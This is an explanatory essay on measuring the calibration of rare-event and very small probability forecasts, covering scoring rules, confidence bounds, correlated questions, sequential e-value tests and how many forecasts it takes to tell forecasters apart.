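# Measuring calibration on rare events and very small probabilities

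## What does it mean for a 1 percent forecast to be right?

A probability forecast assigns a number between 0 and 1 to an uncertain event, such as a 30 percent chance of rain tomorrow or a 1 percent chance of a war this year. Weather services publish such forecasts every day, and seismologists, intelligence analysts, insurers and engineers all rely on them. Meteorologists call the process of checking them forecast verification. It works well for mid-range probabilities, where outcomes accumulate quickly. It is harder for small probabilities, meaning here about 1 percent or less, because the events rarely happen.

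Suppose a forecaster gives a 1 percent chance to a coup in some country within the year, and the coup happens. The forecast may still have been right, because anyone who correctly gives 1 percent to each of a hundred unrelated events should expect one of them to happen on average. But the coup is some evidence against the forecast, since it would have been ten times as likely if the true chance were 10 percent. Suppose a reader was 95 percent sure that events this forecaster puts at 1 percent really have a 1 percent chance, and thought there was a 5 percent chance that the true figure was 10 percent. After the coup, the reader should be only about 66 percent sure that the forecaster's 1 percents are sound. If there had been no coup, the reader's confidence should have risen from 95 percent to 95.4 percent.

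*Ranking Earthquake Forecasts Using Proper Scoring Rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021) cites a calculation that put the chance of an earthquake above magnitude 5.5 near L'Aquila, in central Italy, at roughly 0.1 percent in the days before the 2009 earthquake there. The calculation may have been sound even though the earthquake happened.

*Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) points out that nobody can directly measure the probability of a single event, and that philosophers dispute what such a probability means. We therefore can't check a 1 percent forecast against a true probability, even after the event. In *On Individual Risk* (2014), the statistician Philip Dawid instead compares stated probabilities with what happened over many events, and leaves open whether "true" probabilities exist.

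### Calibration belongs to a set of forecasts

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies: a forecaster who gives 1 percent to 300 events is calibrated on them if 3 happen. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, gives a more general definition. Take any finite set of forecasts p₁, p₂, … and write y = 1 for each event that happens and y = 0 for each that does not. The forecasts are calibrated on that set if

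Σ pᵢ = Σ yᵢ,

that is, if the probabilities add up to the number of events. A single 1 percent forecast can never pass this test. Its sum is 0.01, and the count is either 0 or 1.

The general definition also lets errors cancel, which matters a good deal for small probabilities. Suppose a forecaster gives 1 percent to 100 events and 50 percent to another 100, so that the probabilities add up to 51. If 4 of the 1 percent events and 47 of the 50 percent events happen, the total is 51 and the forecaster is calibrated overall, despite being wrong by a factor of four about the unlikely events. So most people who check forecasts use a stricter condition, which Dawid calls probability calibration. Among all the events given the same probability, the fraction that happen should equal that probability.

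Checking a 1 percent forecast means deciding which forecasts to group with it. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau sorted 85 rain forecasts into five classes and compared them with the weather that followed. The lowest class ran from 0 to 19 percent, so his table could not show whether a forecaster had confused 1 percent with 15 percent. Forecasters at the US Storm Prediction Center draw lines on a map around areas where the chance of a tornado within about 25 miles is 2 percent, 5 percent and so on. A point between the 2 and 5 percent lines could count as 2 percent or as a value in between. Herman, Nielsen and Schumacher tested both interpretations in *Probabilistic Verification of Storm Prediction Center Convective Outlooks* (2018) and found that measured reliability depended substantially on which one they used,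 although the tornado probabilities were consistently too low.

Whoever chooses the set of forecasts must do so without looking at the outcomes, as Dawid's definition requires. If the set contains only the 1 percent forecasts that people remember because the event happened, the frequency will be 100 percent.

### Base rate and resolution

The base rate is the frequency of an event in a class of comparable cases. *Verification of the NOAA Space Weather Prediction Center solar flare forecast (1998-2024)* (Camporeale and Berger, 2025) reports at least one X-class solar flare, the strongest class, on 254 of 9,828 days, a base rate of 2.6 percent.

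A forecaster who gave 2.6 percent on every one of those days would have been calibrated but would not have helped anyone tell which days were dangerous. That forecaster lacks resolution, the degree to which someone's probabilities separate the events that happen from those that do not. Flares cluster, and a day with an X-class flare was followed by another such day about one time in five. A forecaster who gave 20 percent on days after an X-class flare and about 2.1 percent on all other days would also have been calibrated, with some resolution. For this reason, Höltgen warns against treating calibration as the only mark of a good forecast.

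Someone again has to choose which cases are comparable. Dawid uses the example of the risk that a man called Sam will die in the next 12 months. An insurer can look up the death rate among men of Sam's age, or among those who also smoke, or who also exercise. Each added detail can change the answer and leaves fewer people to count, until only Sam himself fits the description. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. It is worse for rare events, because even the broad classes hold few cases.

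### Scores

Verifiers often want one number that reflects both calibration and resolution. A scoring rule computes such a number from a forecast and an outcome. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a rule as proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe, and strictly proper if no other statement does as well. A simple rule can easily fail this condition. If the penalty were the distance between forecast and outcome, someone who believes an event has a 1 percent chance would expect a penalty of 0.0198 for forecasting 1 percent, but only 0.01 for forecasting zero. This rule would encourage people to forecast zero for every unlikely event.

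Squaring the distance cures this. The Brier score of a forecast p is

(p − y)²,

and lower is better. A forecast of 1 percent costs 0.0001 if the event does not happen and 0.9801 if it does. Someone who believes 1 percent now expects 0.0099 for saying 1 percent, 0.0100 for saying zero and 0.0115 for saying 5 percent. Honesty wins, if narrowly. Published Brier scores follow several conventions. Brier himself added up the squares for both outcomes, rain and no rain, so that his scores run from 0 to 2 and are twice the modern ones, and Serafini and colleagues also reverse the sign so that higher is better.

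The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Higher scores are better, and a perfect score is zero. A forecast of 1 percent scores ln 0.99 ≈ −0.01 if the event does not happen and ln 0.01 ≈ −4.61 if it does. Like the Brier score, the logarithmic score is strictly proper, but it treats very small probabilities sharply differently.

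Log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), are a scale for probabilities, not a score. A probability of 50 percent has log odds of 0, 1 percent has −4.60, and 0.1 percent has −6.91. Going from 1 percent to 0.1 percent is therefore a change of 2.31 units, while the same drop of 0.9 percentage points from 50 percent is a change of about 0.04. Thinking of small risks in ratios, such as "ten times less likely", is close to thinking in log odds.

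A score also depends on the set of events being forecast. Gneiting and Raftery caution that scores are directly comparable only when they refer to exactly the same situations. In the flare data, a forecaster who repeats the base rate every day gets an average Brier score of 0.025 for X-class flares and 0.163 for the more common M-class flares, which occurred on 2,021 of the same days. The X-class score is more than six times better, even though both forecasts use only the base rate.

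### Thousands of forecasts, a few dozen, or one

How much anyone can learn from all this depends on how often forecasters issue small probabilities.

Daily weather and space weather forecasters issue probabilities thousands of times. A forecaster who gave 1 percent on each of the 9,828 days in the flare record would expect about 98 events, enough for a meaningful comparison with what happened, even though flares come in clusters and the days are not independent. The record was therefore long enough for Camporeale and Berger to conclude that the official US forecasts were poorly calibrated and did no better than simple baselines, such as assuming that tomorrow will be like today. People had used these forecasts for 26 years to plan around radio blackouts and risks to astronauts, and no one had checked the whole record.

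Geopolitics offers a few dozen small probabilities at best. The largest body of evidence comes from forecasting tournaments that the US intelligence community sponsored in the 2010s, which made the "superforecasters", people selected for top accuracy, well known. *False Dichotomy Alert* (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2022) describes more than 400 questions over four years. To distinguish good forecasters from bad ones, the organisers chose events that their question writers thought had a 10 to 90 percent chance of happening. This suited their purpose but provided little evidence about 1 percent forecasts. A forecaster who makes 40 estimates of 1 percent in a tournament should expect 0.4 events. Tetlock and colleagues concede that there are sound statistical reasons to expect their methods of improving forecasts to become less effective as events get rarer, and they report their critics' view that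 it may take centuries to find out who is well calibrated on such events. They answer that anyone who sets priorities among catastrophes is already using probabilities, stated or not, and would do better to improve them.

Some forecasts concern events that cannot be repeated, such as the outbreak of a particular war or human extinction from AI this century, so there is no frequency to compare the number with. A checker can still examine the method that produced the number. Höltgen argues that every probability comes from a prediction method, which simplifies the situation and turns the simplified picture into a number. The method can have a track record on other cases. If it was calibrated on a large sample of cases, it will usually be about as well calibrated on the population they came from, because most large samples resemble their population. This argument requires an unbiased sample,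 which is doubtful for a one-off catastrophe because the cases with known outcomes are mostly short-term and ordinary.

Dawid has a stronger result. If two forecasters work from the same information, and both are calibrated on every subset that someone could pick out using that information, such as Tuesdays after two days of rain, then their forecasts must converge, so the data allow only one set of forecasts in the long run. This requires a long run of forecasts, which a weather forecaster has, so it can't show whether a single estimate of one event was right either.

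### Two senses of "tail"

Writers on risk use "tail" to mean two things, and people arguing about small probabilities often confuse the two. It can mean the low end of the probability scale, where a forecaster might put a yes-or-no event such as a 1 percent chance that a country's flood losses will exceed $1 billion this year. It can also mean the extreme values of a measured quantity, such as the losses themselves, which could be $1 billion or $50 billion.

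Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who writes on extreme events, sets out the difference in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (2019). For many quantities the chance of exceeding a high threshold K falls off roughly as K^(−α), where α is a constant greater than 1. Statisticians call such distributions fat-tailed. Among the cases that do exceed K, the average size is then about

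K · α/(α − 1).

With α = 1.5, the average outcome beyond the threshold K is three times K, and with α = 1.15 it is nearly eight times K. For a thin-tailed quantity, such as one that follows the bell curve, that average is only slightly above K when K is large.

Suppose two hazards each have a 1 percent chance per year of causing losses above $1 billion. If the first is thin-tailed, losses beyond the threshold average little more than $1 billion and contribute about $10 million a year to the expected loss. If the second is fat-tailed with α = 1.5, those losses average $3 billion and contribute $30 million a year. A 1 percent forecast is equally right for both hazards, but an insurer who based both premiums on the first would undercharge for the second and could go bankrupt.

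Taleb concludes that psychologists who find that people overestimate rare dangers may be misreading those people, because someone who gives "too high" a chance of a flood may be allowing for how bad floods can get. He also concludes that a good record on yes-or-no questions is a poor guide to how someone will handle real exposures. His arithmetic is sound, and the warning is serious wherever the size of the harm is open-ended. It has less force for questions that really are yes or no, which Taleb says include elections and the survival of a single patient. Tetlock and colleagues accept that estimating the size of a catastrophe requires other methods, in which forecasters state a whole distribution of outcomes.

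### When the difference decides a policy

On an ordinary chart 1 percent and 0.01 percent are the same dot. Whether the gap matters depends on what someone will do with the number. Höltgen works through the case of an umbrella: carrying it on a dry day costs 1 unit of annoyance, getting wet without it costs 3, and so it pays to carry it whenever the chance of rain is above 25 percent. For a precaution that costs C whatever happens and fully prevents a loss of L, the rule is to act if

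p > C/L.

Suppose a city is considering a flood barrier that costs $10 million a year and would prevent a flood doing $5 billion of damage. The barrier is worth building if the chance of the flood is above 0.2 percent a year. If the chance is 1 percent, the expected loss without the barrier is $50 million a year, so the city should build. If it is 0.01 percent, the expected loss is only $500,000, so the city should not. Failing to build when the chance is 1 percent leaves the city worse off by an average of $40 million a year, while building when it is 0.01 percent leaves it worse off by $9.5 million. The city should build whether the chance is 1 percent or 2 percent, so mistaking one for the other would not change its decision.

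Tetlock and colleagues similarly ask what a prudent US president would have done differently in the autumn of 2019 if intelligence briefings had raised his probability of a pandemic in 2020 from 1 percent to 10 percent. By the same rule, a measure is worth its cost at 1 percent only if it would avert a loss more than 100 times that cost, while at 10 percent the loss need only be more than 10 times the cost.

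## How many forecasts does it take to check a 1 percent or 0.1 percent claim?

Decisions like these depend on whether 1 percent is the right number, and we can check that only with enough past forecasts. The easiest record to analyse is one in which none of the forecast events happened.

Suppose a forecaster gives the same small probability to n independent events and none of them happens. If each has a true probability p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. A checker can reject any value of p that would make the record very unlikely, which by convention means a chance below 5 percent. The borderline value satisfies

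(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

Since ln 0.05 is about −3.00, and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small, the borderline is close to

p = 3/n.

If an event never occurs in n independent cases, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on its probability is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. At that confidence level, it takes 299 cases without the event to reject a probability of 1 percent, 2,995 to reject 0.1 percent, and about 3 million to reject one in a million.

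The rule is best known in medicine. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who have not yet had a disastrous complication with some procedure. After 100 operations without one, a surgeon can say only that the risk is probably below 3 percent. According to *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026), Hanley and Lippman-Hand stressed in 1983 that seeing no events does not show the risk to be zero. The bound gets weaker when it covers many risks at once. If none of 20 complications has occurred in 300 operations, the simplest correction divides the 5 percent chance of error among the 20, and the bound on each rises from 1 percent to about 2 percent.

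The "95 percent" means that, whatever the true probability is, the upper bound will fall below it in at most 5 percent of such records. A reader's confidence that the risk is below 3/n should also depend on what the reader believed beforehand.

### Exact intervals and relative error

When some events have happened, the same reasoning gives a limit on each side. The Clopper-Pearson interval, which Serafini and colleagues use for earthquake forecasts, has as its upper limit the probability at which k or fewer events in n forecasts would have a chance of only 2.5 percent. Its lower limit is the probability at which k or more events would have that chance. Most spreadsheet programs can compute both from the Beta distribution. If B(q; a, b) is the value below which a fraction q of that distribution lies, then

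lower limit = B(0.025; k, n − k + 1)
upper limit = B(0.975; k + 1, n − k).

Suppose a forecaster says 1 percent every time and the events happen exactly 1 percent of the time. The 95 percent interval for the true rate runs from 0.21 to 2.9 percent with 3 events in 300 forecasts, from 0.48 to 1.8 percent with 10 in 1,000, and from 0.81 to 1.2 percent with 100 in 10,000. So the 300-forecast record is compatible with a true rate nearly three times the forecast or just over a fifth of it. If no events occur in n forecasts, the lower limit is zero and the upper limit is about 3.7/n. This is higher than the 3/n given by the rule of three because the interval allows only 2.5 percent for error on that side, rather than 5 percent.

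The standard error of an observed frequency, as a fraction of the true probability, is

√((1 − p)/(np)) ≈ 1/√(np).

Here np is the expected number of events, so precision depends on how many events a record contains. Four expected events give a relative error of 50 percent, and 100 give 10 percent. Measuring a frequency to within 10 percent therefore takes about 10,000 forecasts at 1 percent and 100,000 at 0.1 percent. At one in a billion it takes about 100 billion trials, according to *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which measures how often language models produce very rare outputs. For one word with a probability of about four in a billion, the paper reports a relative error below 1 percent from only about a million runs, because the experimenters could average an estimate computed in each run instead of waiting for the word to appear. This method can't be used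 to check forecasts of coups, because the checker sees only whether a coup happened.

The number of events also limits what anyone can learn about resolution. *Do more observations bring more information in rare events?* (2025) simulated tests for an association between a variable and a rare event. Adding non-events while holding the number of events fixed did not make the tests better at detecting the association.

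### Estimates that are too low fail faster

The number of forecasts needed to catch a forecaster who is wrong depends on how wrong the forecaster is and on two error rates: the chance of rejecting a correct claim and the chance of accepting a wrong one. The table sets both rates at or just below 5 percent and assumes independent events.

| Claimed | True | Forecasts needed | Reject the claim after |
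|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 61 | 3 or more events |
| 1% | 2% | about 1,570 | 23 or more events |
| 1% | 0.5% | about 3,140 | 22 or fewer events |
| 1% | 0.1% | 628 | 2 or fewer events |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | about 15,710 | 23 or more events |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | about 31,420 | 22 or fewer events |

In 1,570 forecasts, a true probability of 1 percent produces 15.7 events on average, and 2 percent produces 31.4. A cut-off between 22 and 23 events separates the two with about a 5 percent chance of error in each direction. Telling 1 percent from 0.5 percent requires the same two averages, which takes twice as many forecasts, or 3,140, because both probabilities are half as large. If the checker accepts a 20 percent chance of missing a wrong claim, about 900 forecasts are enough to tell 1 percent from 2 percent, and about 1,940 to tell 1 percent from 0.5 percent.

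Large errors widen the difference between checking estimates that are too low and checking ones that are too high. Suppose a forecaster gives 0.1 percent to each of 100 independent events, and two of them happen. If the forecaster were right, the chance of two or more would be about 0.5 percent, so the estimates were almost certainly too low. If the forecasts were one in a million, a single event in 10,000 would cast serious doubt on them, because the chance of even one would be 1 percent. Suppose instead that a forecaster gives 1 percent to 100 events whose true probability is 0.1 percent. Most likely none will happen, but that would also happen 37 percent of the time if 1 percent were correct. The checker needs 299 cases in a row without an event, and one may well happen before then. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) gives only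 a 22 percent chance of completing that run when the true probability is 0.5 percent.

An estimate that is too low can be refuted quickly, but it may not be. If the true probability is 1 percent, a forecaster who says 0.1 percent has a 37 percent chance of seeing no events in 100 forecasts. Until an event occurs, that forecaster will look better than a colleague who correctly says 1 percent.

Even 10,000 forecasts may be too few to distinguish a probability of 0.1 percent from one a third as large. Serafini and colleagues compared two such forecasts over 10,000 cells, each a combination of place, time and magnitude. Their method favoured the higher forecast if more than 12 cells had earthquakes, the lower one if fewer than 2 did, and neither if the number was from 2 to 12. If 0.1 percent is right, an average of 10 cells will have earthquakes, and the chance of more than 12 is only about 21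 percent. If the lower forecast is right, the chance of fewer than 2 is about 15 percent.

### Fifteen questions about one outbreak

All these numbers assume independent events, but the events in forecasting questions often share causes. In 2024 the forecasting platform Metaculus asked which of 15 countries would confirm cases of a particular strain of mpox by the end of the year. The virus would either spread to many of them or stay contained to a few, so the 15 answers gave more evidence about calibration than one independent answer would, but less than 15 would.

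Suppose n questions fall into groups of m, and any two outcomes in the same group have a correlation of ρ. Each outcome then tends to move with the m − 1 others in its group, which multiplies the variance of the total number of events by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. The questions therefore carry as much information as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. This is the effective sample size. For 15 mpox questions it is 6.3 if ρ is 0.1, and 1.9 if ρ is 0.5. A record of 300 questions in 20 such groups shrinks to 125 or to about 38.

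A correlation of 0.1 is strong for rare events. If two events each have probability p and their correlation is ρ, the second has probability p + ρ(1 − p) once the first has happened. With p at 1 percent and ρ at 0.1, that is 10.9 percent, so one event makes the other about eleven times as likely. Weaker correlations still matter in large groups of questions. If one event triples the chance of another, from 1 to 3 percent, ρ is only about 0.02, but 100 questions with that correlation between every pair provide about as much information as 34 independent ones.

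Correlation between questions can make correct forecasts look too high or too low. For example, a forecaster might correctly give 1 percent to each of 300 questions, 15 on each of 20 outbreaks, where either all 15 events in an outbreak happen or none do. The chance that no event happens in any outbreak is 82 percent. A checker who treated the questions as independent would calculate 5 percent and wrongly conclude that the forecasts were too high. If one outbreak does spread, 15 events happen together, and the same checker would conclude that the forecasts were far too low.

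If someone forecasts every day for 300 days whether a coup will happen by 31 December, they have made 300 forecasts, but there is only one outcome to check them against. If they instead forecast each day whether a coup will happen that day, there are 300 outcomes, although these may still be correlated.

Since nobody knows the correlations exactly, Metaculus assigned weights by rule and by judgement. It proposed giving a repeated question a weight of a half the second time and a third the third time. Each of N logically linked questions got a weight of log₂(N + 1)/(N + 1), so 64 questions about which team will win a tournament count as roughly six. These weights are rough, but they are usually better than treating every question as independent, which gives each one a weight of one.

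Calibration estimates can be noisy even in large data sets. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) studied 353 million trades in 429,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket, two prediction markets where people buy and sell contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. Le measured how calibration differed between subjects, time horizons and trade sizes. After accounting for the shared outcome of contracts on the same event, Le attributed about half of the measured variation to noise.

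### Checking as results arrive

Few people wait for a planned 1,570th forecast before checking the record. They check every month, or whenever something has gone wrong, and these repeated checks make an ordinary test reject correct claims too often. Suppose the 1 percent claim is correct, and a checker looks after every forecast and rejects the claim if the chance of seeing at least as many events as have occurred so far is below 5 percent. An event in any of the first five forecasts triggers a rejection, and the chance of that is 4.9 percent. By the 35th forecast, the chance of a false rejection has passed 8 percent, and it keeps rising.

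*Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) develops tests that stay valid however often someone looks at the results. They use e-values, which can be thought of as winnings from a bet against the forecaster. The checker starts with $1 and bets at odds that would be fair if the forecaster were right. In that case the checker could not expect to make money, so a large profit is evidence that the forecaster is wrong.

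Take a checker who suspects that events called 1 percent really happen 2 percent of the time. Each event multiplies the checker's money by 0.02/0.01 = 2, and each non-event multiplies it by 0.98/0.99, or about 0.99. If 1 percent is right, the average multiplier is

0.01 × 2 + 0.99 × (0.98/0.99) = 1.

The chance of the money ever reaching 1/α dollars is then at most α, by a theorem called Ville's inequality. The checker can look at the total after every forecast and reject the claim if it reaches $20, with at most a 5 percent chance of rejecting a true claim. Five events in the first 51 forecasts would be enough to reject it, as would ten in the first 397. If the true probability is 2 percent, the checker will need between about 770 and 940 forecasts on average, compared with 1,570 for the fixed test.

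A checker who suspects that 1 percent is too high bets the other way. If the suspected figure is 0.1 percent, each non-event multiplies the money by 0.999/0.99 and each event divides it by ten. Reaching $20 takes 332 event-free forecasts, and each event adds about 250 to the number needed. Betting that the events never happen reaches $20 after 299 event-free forecasts, as in the rule of three, but a single event leaves the checker with nothing.

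When forecasts overlap, the checker cannot simply multiply the results together. If someone asks every month whether a coup will happen within the next 12 months, one coup can settle a dozen questions. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (Grob, Daniele and Ziegel, 2026) describes a remedy from earlier work by Arnold and colleagues. The checker splits the monthly questions into 12 series, each containing every twelfth month, and bets on each series separately. To keep the false rejection rate at 5 percent while looking continuously, the checker can reject the forecasts only once the highest sums reached so far in the 12 series average about $135, instead of $20.

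Checking forecasts continuously can also show when a forecaster went wrong. Grob and colleagues tested inflation forecasts for the United States, the euro area and Switzerland and found that failures clustered in periods such as the global financial crisis and the surge in prices after the pandemic. Tests on the whole record often missed these failures, because forecasts that are too low in one period can cancel out forecasts that are too high in another. With small probabilities, however, a bad period may contain only one or two events.

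### Two forecasters, and a trillion questions

The checker can also ask which of two forecasters is better, rather than comparing one forecaster with reality. It then matters a great deal whether both answer the same questions.

MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, calculates how much luck affects such contests. If every event has a 50 percent chance, a forecaster whose probabilities are off by ten percentage points has a 16 percent chance of beating a perfect forecaster on the Brier score over 100 questions, and a 2 percent chance over 400. MacKay's formula for two forecasters who answer the same questions also applies to small probabilities. If the true probability is 1 percent, and one forecaster says 1 percent while the other says 2 percent, the first needs about 1,600 questions for the same 98 percent chance of winning that a perfect forecaster has over 400 questions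 in the earlier example.

Real tournaments are smaller than that. A simulation in Metaculus Journal's *Comparing two forecasters in an ideal world* spread true probabilities evenly between 0 and 1. A forecaster who was off by 6.5 percentage points on average still beat a perfect one in about 24 percent of 50-question tournaments.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a more extreme comparison in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). Forecaster F knows the true probability of every event and states it. Forecaster G knows it too but never goes below 1 percent, so G says 1 percent even when the true probability is one in a million. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and F and G answer different questions. Narayanan and Kapoor say each must answer on the order of a hundred million questions with the logarithmic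 score, or a trillion with the Brier score, before F has a 95 percent chance of a better average score. They conclude that if a forecaster systematically overestimates such risks, "it is simply empirically undetectable".

Their calculation keeps track only of powers of ten. Redoing it with the constants takes three steps. Write ε for G's floor of 0.01.

The first step is F's average advantage per question, d. The two differ only when p is below ε, which is true of one question in 100. On such a question G's expected Brier score is worse by (ε − p)². Adding this up over all p from 0 to ε gives

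d = ε³/3 ≈ 0.00000033.

With the logarithmic score, G's expected loss is p ln(p/ε) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − ε)), which adds up to

d ≈ ε²/4 + ε³/6 ≈ 0.0000252.

The second step is to estimate the noise. Scores vary a great deal from question to question, mostly because some events are harder to predict than others and some forecasters get lucky. The variance of a single score, v, is 1/4 for the logarithmic score and 7/180 (about 0.039) for the Brier score. Narayanan and Kapoor use about 0.1 for both.

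The third step compares the two. When F and G answer N different questions each, the difference between their average scores has a variance of 2v/N. F has a 95 percent chance of being ahead when d is 1.645 times the standard deviation, so

N = 1.645² × 2v/d².

This gives 2.1 billion questions each for the logarithmic score and 1.9 trillion for the Brier score. For the contest as Narayanan and Kapoor set it up, their Brier figure was right to within a factor of two, and their logarithmic figure was about 20 times too low.

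Now let F and G answer the same questions. On the 99 questions in 100 where the true probability is above 1 percent, they give identical answers and get identical scores, so all that noise cancels. What matters is the variance w of the difference between their two scores on one question. This is about ε²/4 + ε³/3 for the logarithmic score and ε⁴/3 for the Brier score, and the number of questions becomes

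N = 1.645² × w/d².

| Score | Different questions, each | Same questions | Of these, below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 2.1 billion | 108,000 | about 1,080 |
| Brier | 1.9 trillion | 81,000 | about 810 |

Sharing the questions cuts the number needed by a factor of about 20,000 for one score and more than 20 million for the other. The last two columns are approximate because they use the bell curve, which is less accurate when only four or five events with probabilities below 1 percent are expected to happen. A more exact calculation puts F's chance of winning with these numbers at about 93 or 94 percent.

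Nearly all of the 108,000 questions are also useless for this purpose, because F and G give the same forecast on them. A checker who could pick out the questions on which G forecasts 1 percent would need only about a thousand of them, as the last column shows. Picking questions by forecast is legitimate because the checker can do it before knowing any outcome.

Checking G takes as many as a thousand forecasts only because the true probabilities in this group average 0.5 percent, so G is typically wrong by a factor of about two. Narayanan and Kapoor are more worried about a forecaster who says 1 percent when the truth is one in a million, an error that would be much easier to catch. If 299 independent events each have a one-in-a-million chance, the probability that none happens is 99.97 percent, and a record with no events is then grounds for rejecting 1 percent. A gross overestimate of small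 risks can therefore be detected if there are a few hundred suitable questions. Distinguishing one in 10,000 from one in a million is much harder and takes about 30,000 event-free cases. These calculations don't show that such questions resemble human extinction, the subject of Narayanan and Kapoor's wider argument.

### Finding a thousand unlikely events

People who write forecasting questions mostly avoid unlikely events. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to write 1,499 questions about the news and resolve them a few months later. They list a "non-extreme base rate" among the main qualities of a good question. They had planned to discard as trivial any question that a simple forecaster put below 2 percent or above 98 percent, and kept these only because there were so few. Le's enormous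 data set excludes trades at prices below 5 cents or above 95 cents, so it cannot be used to test a 1 percent forecast. Such limits make sense for comparing forecasters on ordinary questions, as did the 10 to 90 percent range in the intelligence community's tournaments.

Checking forecasts of unlikely events also requires unusually accurate answers. When an expert checked 100 of the questions by hand, Bosse and colleagues found one "yes" that should have been "no", one error the other way, and two questions that should have had no answer at all. Such mistakes hardly matter for 50 percent forecasts. But if a checker wrongly records 1 percent of non-events as events, perfectly calibrated 1 percent forecasts will appear to come true about 2 percent of the time, and 0.1 percent forecasts about 1.1 percent of the time. One error in 100 is too few to give a reliable rate, and mistakes may be rarer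 for very improbable events. Still, anyone checking small probabilities should verify every apparent event by hand, which is feasible because there will be few of them. Missed events are harder to find because, as Bosse and colleagues observe, a lack of news reports is good evidence that a famous event did not happen but poor evidence about an obscure one.

Careful checking took the expert an average of 13 minutes per question, so 1,080 questions would take only about 234 hours, or six working weeks. It is much harder to find a thousand unlikely events that are independent of one another and similar enough to the event of interest for the record to be relevant. The world has only about 200 countries, so a forecaster who estimates the risk of a coup in each of them once a year would need five years to make 1,000 forecasts. Those forecasts would not be fully independent either, because a single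 regional crisis could raise the risk in a dozen countries at once.

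## How do scoring rules reward and punish small probabilities?

With so few events to go on, a checker might hope that a better scoring rule would get more out of them. The two common rules do treat small probabilities very differently. Take an event with true probability p and a forecaster who states q. Under the Brier score, the forecaster's expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

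Even a perfect forecaster pays the p(1 − p), so the error itself costs (q − p)². Under the logarithmic score the expected penalty is −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q), and the error costs

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

Statisticians call this quantity the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

| Truth | Stated | Cost of the error, Brier | Cost of the error, logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51% | 0.0001 | 0.0002 |
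| 0.1% | 1% | 0.000081 | 0.0067 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.000081 | 0.0141 |
| One in a million | 1% | 0.0001 | 0.0100 |
| 1% | One in a million | 0.0001 | 0.0822 |
| 0.1% | 0 | 0.000001 | Infinite |

Under the Brier score, stating 1 percent for an event whose true probability is 0.1 percent adds less to a forecaster's expected penalty than stating 51 percent for a fair coin. Under the logarithmic score, that tenfold overestimate adds 34 times as much as the error about the coin, and a tenfold underestimate, stating 0.1 percent when the true probability is 1 percent, adds 70 times as much.

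When both probabilities are small, the logarithmic cost is close to

p(r − 1 − ln r), where r = q/p.

The bracket is 6.7 for a tenfold overestimate, 1.4 for a tenfold underestimate and 5.9 for a thousandfold underestimate. So a forecaster facing a true risk of 0.1 percent does slightly better on average by saying one in a million than by saying 1 percent, despite the logarithmic score's reputation for harshness towards underestimates. The score has that reputation because it penalises underestimates through rare, large losses. In 999 cases out of 1,000, the forecaster who says one in a million beats an accurate colleague by 0.001, and in the remaining case loses to that colleague by 6.9. The table shows a larger average penalty for saying 0.1 percent when the truth is 1 percent than for the reverse because the event happens ten times as often when the true risk is 1 percent.

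### Scores as mixtures of decisions

Whether a scoring rule should penalize a tenfold error in the tail more than a one-percentage-point error at even odds depends on who uses the forecasts. A precaution is worth taking if the probability of the event exceeds C/L, the precaution's cost divided by the loss it prevents. We call this threshold c and measure all costs and losses in units of L. A user who acts on a forecast q takes the precaution if q is above c. If the user takes the precaution and the event does not happen, they have wasted c. If the user does not take it and the event happens, they lose 1 − c more than they would have with the precaution.

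Now imagine one user at every threshold from 0 to 1 and add up their losses. If the event does not happen, everyone with a threshold below q has wasted money, and the total is

∫₀^q c dc = q²/2.

If it does happen, everyone with a threshold above q was unprotected, and the total is

∫_q^1 (1 − c) dc = (1 − q)²/2.

Doubling these two totals gives the Brier score. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) works through this calculation and leaves the logarithmic version as an exercise. The solution is to weight each user by 1/(c(1 − c)), which turns the totals into −ln(1 − q) and −ln q.

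Mark Schervish proved in 1989 that, apart from some technical exceptions, every proper score for yes-or-no events is a mixture of this kind, with some weight w(c) on each threshold c. Any non-negative weight gives a proper score. Leonard Savage had given an equivalent description in 1971, which derives each proper score from a convex curve φ. According to *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023), the curve is t² for the Brier score and t ln t + (1 − t) ln(1 − t) for the logarithmic score. The expected penalty for stating q when the true probability is p, beyond the penalty for stating p, is the height of the curve at p above the tangent drawn at q. The weight w is the curve's second derivative.

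A wrong forecast misleads only the users whose thresholds lie between p and q, and each of them loses |c − p| on average. The cost of an error is therefore

∫ |c − p| w(c) dc, taken between p and q.

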